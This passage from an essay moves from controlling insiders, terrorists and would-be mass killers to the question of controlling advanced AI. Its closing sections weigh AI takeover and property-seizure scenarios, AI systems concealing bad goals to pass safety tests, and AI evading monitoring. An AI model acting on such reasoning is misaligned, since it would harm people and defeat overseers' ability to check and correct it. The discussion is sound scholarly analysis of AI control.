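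Some of the cases involve people at the centre of the protective system. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Russia, could search the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him. In Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker gains a great deal by learning about the defence before he acts, and Hanssen's job gave him access to that information.

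Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Her officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community, and two of them killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for purely personal or political reasons. The advice is reasonable, but her reason was serious. Moving every Sikh guard would have treated many loyal men as suspects to stop two, which is the usual problem with trying to predict rare violence.

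### Two keys and one conspiracy

The standard precaution against insiders is a two-person rule, which prevents anyone from carrying out a dangerous act alone. If two keyholders each have a one in 1,000 chance of turning traitor in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that both turn that year is one in a million. The reasoning behind the separation of powers is similar, since a corrupt minister can do less harm if he needs the agreement of a judge who has no reason to help him.

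The calculation fails if the same cause can turn both people. Let *q* be the chance that either keyholder turns for his own reasons, and *c* the chance that something turns both at once. Then

*chance that both turn = c + (1 − c) × q²*

If *c* is only one in 10,000, the chance that both turn is about 101 in a million, a hundred times higher than before. Choosing more trustworthy people would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from *c*.

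Friendship, a shared grievance, an order from the same boss or a threat can all have this effect. In Northern Ireland in 2004, robbers stole £26 million from a bank whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the robbers forced the managers to help by kidnapping their families. Checking the managers' characters could not have prevented that. Independence failed to a lesser degree in Shipman's case, where the second doctor was honest but got the facts from Shipman.

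Conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in the database of guarded sites. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none of them called a group of insiders a highly credible threat. The 10 per cent may overstate the danger at a well-run site, since the database can't include plots that a two-person rule prevented, but the share is still too large to ignore.

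Managers can make collusion harder by choosing each shift's pair of guards at random. If two of a site's 50 guards are conspirators, they will serve together on only one shift in 1,225, on average. Political institutions are harder to protect in this way. A president and a parliamentary majority from the same party share interests and know each other well, and Hume's point about parties suggests that each will approve of what the other does.

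### When more guards make things worse

Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that responding to failures by adding more guards can increase the risk at nuclear sites. Suppose outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a site in a given year, each guard independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping them, and each guard has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing the same damage himself.

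| Guards | Outsiders succeed | A guard turns | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.30% | 0.43% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 0.40% | 0.46% |

A fourth guard does more harm than good. If the guards were ten times less likely to turn against the site, the best number would be six, so a site with more loyal guards can use more of them.

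Adding guards may also make each one work less hard, because each relies on the others. In the months before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he had been writing to a foreign terrorist. Each thought the other was monitoring his messages, but neither was. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Errors with a common cause could make the system less safe as guards were added, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence, the third mechanism, did not make the system backfire.

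Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, asked whether these effects cancel the value of extra guards at the numbers sites actually employ. The answer depends on how often guards turn against the sites they protect, which is very hard to estimate because it happens rarely.

### People who need no guard

Most people wouldn't kill a neighbour even if they were sure to get away with it. Tyler argues that people often obey the law because they think the authorities are entitled to make rules and that they themselves have a duty to follow them. He calls this legitimacy, and says it influences behaviour more than the risk of punishment does. In a study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. People are more likely to see the police and courts as legitimate if officers and judges let them state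 their case, apply the rules consistently and treat them with respect.

This evidence is weaker for murder than for everyday offences, and polite policing is unlikely to deter someone who is determined to kill. People who already obey the law may also be more inclined to say they respect it, so obedience could partly cause the stated respect.

Legitimacy can still help stop him, because other people decide whether to report him. Tyler writes that people who think the authorities deserve their help are more willing to report crimes and identify offenders. The Southport attacker's parents withheld that kind of help. Fair treatment may also prevent some insiders from turning against their employer. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 per cent of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Many people lose their jobs without sabotaging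 anything, but handling complaints properly takes an employer little effort.

If good will prevents so much harm, rules that weaken it could backfire. Suppose that 100 of a town's 10,000 people would commit a crime if they faced no punishment, and the other 9,900 would not consider it. A new threat of punishment deters half of the 100. But it also insults the 9,900, and one in 100 of them starts to weigh the gain from the crime against the punishment. That adds 99 potential offenders, and the threat deters about half of them too. The town ends up with about 100 offenders, as many as it had at the start.

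The economist Samuel Bowles makes this objection to the maxim about knaves. He argues that the effects of good will and incentives aren't independent, so a rule designed for selfish people may make others behave more selfishly. In one of his examples, Boston's fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a 15-day limit, and ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before.

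### The day-care fines

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents arrived late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels per child (less than three dollars at the time) for being more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the centres with the fine, late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier level and did not fall when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

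The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine let them think of the extra time as something they had paid for. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues write in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* that the fine turned the extra care "into a commodity".

But Gneezy and Rustichini also argue that the fine may have given parents new information. The parents' agreement with the centres had not specified what would happen to a parent who was often late. Suppose a mother thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the centre would expel her child if she came late, and that finding another place would cost her 1,000 shekels. Coming late then had an expected cost of 50 shekels. When the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, she learned that it would not expel anyone, and coming late became cheaper. She still knew this after the centre dropped the fine.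 This explanation does not depend on good will, so the experiment is weaker evidence that incentives destroy good will than people often assume.

A French city also fined late parents, but after a year lateness had not gone up as it had in Haifa. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude the child as a last resort. The city also explained the fine to parents by describing the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The scheme changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the heavier penalty or the better explanation made the difference.

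### A reply on behalf of the devils

A defender of Kant can accept that most people have good will and that it is useful, because Kant claimed only that a state is possible without it. Rules are needed for the minority who lack it, and since nobody can reliably pick them out, the rules have to apply to everyone. Kant also thought that people acquire good morals by living under a good constitution, which is the opposite of crowding out.

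Some evidence supports him. Tyler describes a study in which police trained to treat people fairly saturated high-crime areas. Crime fell and the police gained legitimacy. Threats and good will can therefore work together, at least when those making the threats behave decently.

Restraining the enforcers is a harder problem, because the rules then depend on someone carrying them out even when it is against their own interest. But the defender can reply that a society may need few such people. Suppose that only 10 per cent of officials would report a crime when doing so would harm them, and that a corrupt minister needs five officials, chosen at random, to keep quiet. The chance that all five do is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). If he needs 20 to keep quiet, the chance falls to 12 per cent, so a small honest minority can expose most plots if enough people know about them.

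This works only if the minister can't choose the officials, and if someone acts on the report. A minister who appoints his friends can get rid of the honest 10 per cent before he starts. Linda Reynolds reported Shipman, but the investigation that followed failed to stop him.

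## Harms so large that one success is too many

If guards stop 99 of every 100 people who come to a city to stab someone, the city is well protected. The same rate would not be enough if each of the 100 could kill a million people. After ordinary violence, the survivors can repair the damage and improve their defences, so we can judge control by how much harm it prevents. When one attack could kill a large part of humanity, we should judge control by the chance that no attack succeeds.

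### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
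| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. To reduce that to 1 per cent, defenders would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. Three measures that each halve every attempt's chance of success would remove seven-eighths of the expected harm, but if a single success is catastrophic, they would still leave a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe.

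The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, made the same point after it tried to kill the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where her party was holding its conference. Thatcher survived, but the bomb killed five people and injured more than 30, according to RTÉ. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* quotes the IRA's subsequent statement: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

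The statement leaves out the risk that attackers will be caught after they fail. The police caught the man who had planted the bomb, and the IRA never killed Thatcher. Suppose a team has a 1 per cent chance of success each time it tries, and the police catch it after half of its failures. Its chance of ever succeeding is only about 2 per cent, even if it keeps trying until it is caught. But if 50 such teams try, the chance that at least one succeeds is back to 63 per cent, so arrests help much less when there are many attackers.

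The formula also assumes that nobody learns. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If each failure teaches the defenders enough to cut the next attempt's chance by a twentieth, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds is about 18 per cent, even if the attempts never stop. If the attackers learn instead, and their chance grows by a twentieth each time, they are about 98 per cent likely to have succeeded by the sixtieth attempt. Defenders often learn most from attacks that do some damage, but those lessons come too late if the first successful attack is the catastrophe.

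Attempts may also succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose there are even odds that a defence is perfect or that it has a flaw which gives every attacker a 2 per cent chance. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63 to 43 per cent, because all the successes would come in the case where the flaw exists. Defenders who found and repaired that flaw would also remove the whole risk.

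### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that a nuclear bomb instead needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce.

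His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

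Some of those people would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". They might act out of ideological hatred, revenge or delusion, or just to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

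Most usual methods of control work poorly against a black ball. Threats don't deter the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker is certain to be caught. A government can't take away the materials if they are as common as glass and batteries. If it suppresses the idea, somebody else may discover it.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation with a new technology. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting the number of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 then helps only if the number needed lies between those two figures, so it lowers the risk by about 8 per cent.

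Bostrom therefore concludes that a general defence would need two things. The first is preventive policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. If it cost $140 per person a year, the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The second requirement is global governance strong enough to compel every state to take part, since an attacker could prepare in any country that refused. Global governance would also address another danger he describes, in which a new weapon gives states a strong reason to strike first.

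### Tyranny, error and abuse

Bostrom lists serious objections to his own remedies. Total surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might stop saying anything unusual. If a vicious ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a better way. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks. A comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology exists.

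The repeated-attempts formula also applies to the remedy. If a world government has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of falling to tyrants whom nobody can then remove, the chance that this happens within a century is 39 per cent. In Bostrom's scenario, software and people monitor the officers who watch the recordings, but somebody would have to monitor that software and those people too, as with Kant's devils.

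Errors would also be frequent. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. At that ratio, catching 8,000 plotters would mean jailing 800,000 innocent people. No existing test is nearly that accurate. A test that cleared 95 per cent of harmless people would wrongly flag about 400 million people worldwide.

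Bostrom thinks it might be too late to start building any of this after a black ball appears. A complete surveillance system would take many years to build, while somebody could turn a published discovery into a weapon within days. He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. That would reduce the everyday intrusion but not the risk of abuse, since a future government would only have to switch it on.

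The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on whether mass destruction is getting easier. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that it is, and also warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, the world would be accepting a large and lasting risk of tyranny to avoid a danger that may never arise.

### A model of how long civilisation lasts

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, tried to put numbers on the danger. He wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and suspected that biotechnology might destroy most of them. His model has two quantities. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and *P* is the probability that each of them uses it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that civilisation survives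 for *y* years is

*C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)*

This is the repeated-attempts formula, counting each person in each year as one attempt. The median lifetime of such civilisations is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years, and the mean is always less than 1 ÷ (*E* × *P*). Multiplying the number of capable people by ten therefore cuts the expected lifetime to a tenth, unless each person becomes ten times less likely to act.

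Sotos puts *E* at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far it could rise, he searched a database of medical research and found that almost 180,000 people had each written at least five articles involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He claims only that many of them might be able to end civilisation if someone discovered a suitable technique, not that they could do it now. If 10,000 people could do it and each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 700 years, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the first ten. With all 180,000, the median would be 39 years. If a million people had the means, keeping the ten-year risk at 1 per cent would require each person's annual chance to be below one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature.

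Sotos's model assumes that people act independently, that the first use always ends civilisation and that near misses change nothing. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper shows how much the second assumption matters. In Cooper's model, each of the ten billion members of a growing population has a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills half the population. Sotos's formula predicts that a civilisation with that many potential attackers would last less than a day. In Cooper's model, civilisation lasted 8,000 years on average, presumably because the survivors could multiply again and a smaller population contained fewer attackers.

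Uncertainty about *P* also makes the long-range forecasts too gloomy. Suppose 10,000 people have the means, and we think *P* is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives a chance of over 99 per cent that civilisation ends within 1,000 years. Calculating the two cases separately and averaging the results gives about 50 per cent. Nobody knows *P* even that well, so the model is more useful for showing how safe each person would have to be than for predicting when civilisation will end.

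### Aum Shinrikyo

The record so far is more reassuring than these models. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best-known group that has tried to kill on a very large scale. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, wrote that no other group had by then tried to do so with biological agents.

Much of what we know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme comes from interviews with the cult's former leaders, published by Yuki, Hough and colleagues in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the findings. The cult grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. Yet its biological attacks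 apparently hurt nobody. One member nearly drowned in a tank of the supposed poison but showed no sign of illness. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Fewer people died than at Port Arthur the following year, where a single gunman killed 35.

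Richard Danzig, who led the interview project, blamed the biological failures partly on a lack of practical skill. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. Its members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and they tended to lose interest when a project became technically hard, so a more disciplined group might have got further.

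The cult kept trying after each failure, and the authorities missed a chance to stop it. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, the police collected samples but did not test them until after the attack on the underground.

Serious attempts have also been too rare to show that success is very unlikely. Even if we could count ten attempts by competent groups, all of them failures, the success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a rate that high would produce ten failures in a row about one time in 20. That rate would be intolerable for a weapon that could kill millions.

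### Too few killers or too little skill

One of the two main explanations for this record is that people who want to cause mass death rarely have the ability to do it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism, and answers that most people don't want to commit it. The few who do seldom have deep biological expertise, and someone who has spent ten years acquiring it usually has a career and colleagues to lose.

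The other explanation is that plenty of people would do it if they knew how. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that a powerful AI system would give malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence they lack. If such people had an easy way to kill millions, he said in a quote published by Transformer, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

The two explanations can both be partly true, but they imply different outcomes when skill becomes easier to acquire. Teaching everyone biology adds few attackers if hardly anyone wants mass death, but if many people want it and lack of skill has been stopping them, anything that makes them more competent is dangerous.

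In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera explains why skill has been such a strong barrier. Making a bioweapon takes many steps, and all of them have to work. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole plan succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. She thinks AI helps substantially with the early research but much less with the physical work, so the overall odds remain very low.

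If AI raised the chance of success at one of the seven steps from 50 to 90 per cent, the plan's chance of success would rise from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent. If it did the same for three steps, the plan's chance would be 4.6 per cent. Any one attempt would still probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would rise from about 8 to 37 per cent.

### Whether AI helps people without training

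AI already makes a large difference on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that untrained people who could use AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those who had only the internet. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

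Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 per cent on a demanding test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models 55 to 61 per cent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps in a real laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to the internet, and gave a randomly chosen half of them leading AI models as well, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked on tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube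 more helpful than any single AI model.

The participants with AI did tend to get further before they failed. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or slightly lowered the chance of success.

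The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder for both groups. The models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

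According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. A better model may not help much if novices fail because they are clumsy with their hands, but it could correct wrong advice, so the trial is weak evidence that novices will do as badly in future.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. Aum's chief biologist was not a novice, but he lacked experience with the right kind of organism. A model that could fill such a gap would be more dangerous in his hands than in a beginner's. Trials of novices can't measure that danger, and GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for work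 to begin on trials with experts. It also recommends repeating such trials every six months.

Forecasters asked about the trial seem to think that skill is only part of the barrier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. If lack of skill were all that held attackers back, we might expect the likelihood to rise about fivefold. But human-caused outbreaks include laboratory accidents, so we can't infer much from the forecast about how many people want to cause one.

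According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative, so the immediate concern is people who use AI for such projects.

### Guarding the steps that remain hard

Governments have options between doing nothing and watching everyone. Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures against biological attacks, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The article also cites RAND's view that no single safeguard can prevent such misuse and that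 several layers are needed.

These measures work only while an attacker needs something that the authorities can watch, so they would fail against a true black ball. Against current dangers, they seem to offer a much better trade-off than the Panopticon, because the burden falls mainly on laboratories and their suppliers, and a government that abused its power to inspect DNA orders could not use it to watch every citizen.

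## The argument from controlling humans to controlling AI

People who compare dangerous AI systems with dangerous people have drawn opposite conclusions. Optimists say that most of us live safely among strangers whose values we don't share because we all live under the same law, which could protect us from AI systems too. Pessimists say that no society has ever stopped all of its killers, so nobody should expect to control AI systems that are smarter than those killers. Both sides start from claims about people that are roughly true, but they disagree about what would change if the danger came from AI.

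### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson made the optimistic case in a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values". He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like in future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones without values of their own. Experts at a workshop around the same time would accept very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

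Hanson asks us to imagine having to leave our country and choose another. We would want cheap goods, buyers for our skills and little danger from thieves and killers. We wouldn't look for a place where people are stupid and sickly, and we probably wouldn't choose by a survey of their values. He applies the same reasoning to immigrants. A country should want capable people who obey the law. Their other values matter only a little, for example when they like the same hiking trails as everyone else and crowd them. Hanson would choose robots in the same way, at least while they are not vastly more capable than people. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, we needn't care much what they want.

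For the later period, when robots are vastly more capable, Hanson compares our position to that of someone choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has little labour to sell, so what matters most is whether the locals respect her property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably on what they own, provided the robots keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves. Suppose people own everything today and will one day own 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times as large. They will be ten times as rich, but only if the owners of the other 99 per cent respect their property.

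Hanson returned to the subject in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had written that we can't expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful AI system is merely neutral about their existence. Hanson answered that people evolved to fear strangers, but that trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between people who have little in common. Richer neighbours may outbid us for houses with a sea view, he argued, but that problem gets worse if they share our tastes. He accepted that war and theft are real dangers, but thought nations avoid them mainly by making commitments and monitoring important acts, which requires little sympathy. He later added that he wasn't saying we have nothing to fear from robots. He advised living among them and sharing the same institutions, so that many alliances would include both humans and robots.

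### Why the strong might spare the weak

Readers of the 2009 post objected that robots could exterminate us. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied that working people could do the same to retirees today. They don't, partly because it would be hard to organise and partly because everyone would then wonder which group was next. Retirees also have ties to many other people, who would warn them and take their side.

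Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, asked whether these reasons would still hold for machines. She points out that the simple argument for expecting a powerful AI system to rob people considers only one system and one person. In that case, the system gains by taking the person's property once the property is worth more, after the cost of taking it, than anything the person could produce. In a large group where nobody is stronger than all the rest combined, law works as a promise by nearly everyone to side with the victim. A would-be robber then faces two obstacles that don't depend on human nature. He has to recruit a new majority in secret, and anyone he approaches may report him. Even if he succeeds, he has shown that a majority can loot a minority, and some of his partners may be in the next minority.

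We can work out roughly how strong the fear of being next has to be. Let people own a share *h* of all wealth, and let *n* equally rich AI systems own the rest. If they seize the human share and divide it equally, each one's holding grows from (1 − *h*)/*n* to 1/*n*. But suppose the precedent also gives each of them a chance *q* of later losing everything. On average the robbery leaves them worse off if

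*q > h*

If people own 1 per cent of all wealth, a 2 per cent chance of becoming the next victim is enough to make robbing them not worthwhile for an AI system, but if they own 90 per cent, the chance would have to be above 90 per cent. So the fear of being next protects Hanson's retirees fairly well, but it would do little during the transition, when people still own most things. People would then be safe only while the AI systems were too weak to rob them.

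Grace adds that some of what keeps the peace may be specific to humans, such as compassion and the wish to conform. Most of us wouldn't want to rob the elderly anyway, so the fact that we don't is poor evidence for the power of law. She thinks a better test is how majorities treat criminals, foreigners and hated minorities. Her impression is that law usually protects even these groups to some extent, but she had not studied the question closely.

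She also warns against an obvious dividing line between machines and people. If AI systems all expect the law to stop at that line, robbing people sets no precedent for robbing a machine, and *q* falls almost to zero. Like Hanson, she therefore favours one set of laws for everyone. She thinks we would be safer among many different kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, because nobody could then say exactly where the line was.

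Another reason Grace gives for relying on rules when dealing with something cleverer than ourselves is that they are easier to check. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but it is nearly impossible to find out whether its policy on toilet breaks is the best one according to some agreed set of values.

### Whether AI systems would include us in their law

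Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they note that nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AI systems might be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build another system they all trust, while people could do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the real power despite those laws.

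*The case for AI property rights* (2026), by the blogger Guive, defends Hanson's view. Guive argues that the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would easily win a war. He doubts that AI systems could easily verify one another's honesty, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built system. He adds that the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe even though Amazon is far better organised than he is.

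These examples help his case less than they seem to, because both the strong and the weak in them are human. An American in Ohio can imagine Congress turning on Ohio next, but he doesn't feel threatened when a farmer takes eggs from a hen. We don't know which of these an AI system would see as closer to robbing a human. Guive himself says that taking everything probably did benefit the British when they colonised Tasmania, where a far more powerful society suddenly met a separate and much weaker one. He expects AI to arrive more gradually and in organisations that mix humans and AI, and puts the chance of a very rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent.

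Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that law could keep the peace but argue that present law makes conflict likely because it leaves humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For example, peace might be worth 3 to each side, a successful surprise attack 4, defeat 0 and a fight between two prepared sides 1. Attacking then gives either side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks, so both attack and each get 1 instead of 3.

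Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that the two sides can make a long series of small, profitable deals. If future trade adds 2 to the value of peace, bringing it to 5, neither side gains by attacking first as long as it expects the other to stay peaceful. Guive notes that this proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. Hanson's retirees have hardly any to sell, so the remedy seems best suited to the earlier period.

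### Options and incentives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), agrees with Hanson that society relies heavily on managing people whose aims differ, by limiting their options (what they could do if they tried) and shaping their incentives (what it makes sense for them to do). In his example, a contractor called Bob and his employer each want money for themselves. Bob doesn't have to share his employer's goals, because the employer pays him for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on social and legal pressures that discourage theft.

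But the arrangement depends on how capable Bob is. If he were better at hacking, he might be able to get into the account without anyone knowing. He would also have less reason to hold back if he were better at avoiding detection. The man in the choice model of deterrence who refrains when his chance of capture is above 20 per cent will not steal from an employer who catches 30 per cent of thieves. If he learns to halve his chance of capture to 15 per cent, he will steal, although his wishes and the penalty have not changed.

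Carlsmith concludes that these methods work for AI only if security, monitoring and enforcement keep pace with what the systems can do. People could use weaker or more trustworthy AI systems to help, as an employer might hire a good accountant to watch Bob. In a 2025 essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he says the central difficulty in blocking harmful options is strategies that humans couldn't have anticipated or couldn't detect. This also limits Grace's point about rules, since an inspector can enforce a rule only against conduct she notices.

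In a 2024 essay about Hanson, Carlsmith objects that Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives will still protect humans if AI systems have most of the hard power. He also rejects the charge that fear of AI is a kind of intolerance, since tolerant people may still fear a neighbour who likes murder. But he accepts Hanson's uncomfortable point that human values have changed greatly over the centuries and would keep changing without AI, so anyone who wants to guarantee that the future has good values may end up wanting to control future people as well.

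### The case that control is impossible

The pessimistic argument is that nobody has ever fully controlled malicious people, and an AI system more capable than people would be at least as hard to control, so nobody will fully control it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan comes close to making this argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion piece for Scientific American. He argues that safety tests can't reveal an AI system's goals, because infinitely many good and bad goals fit the same results, and a system with bad goals does best by hiding them. In his view, we can get AI to behave adequately only in the way we get people to, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad.

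Infinitely many motives also fit a colleague's good behaviour, but most of us are right to trust our colleagues, because very few people are secretly planning to kill us. We need to know how common hidden bad goals are, and we can't learn that by counting the possibilities.

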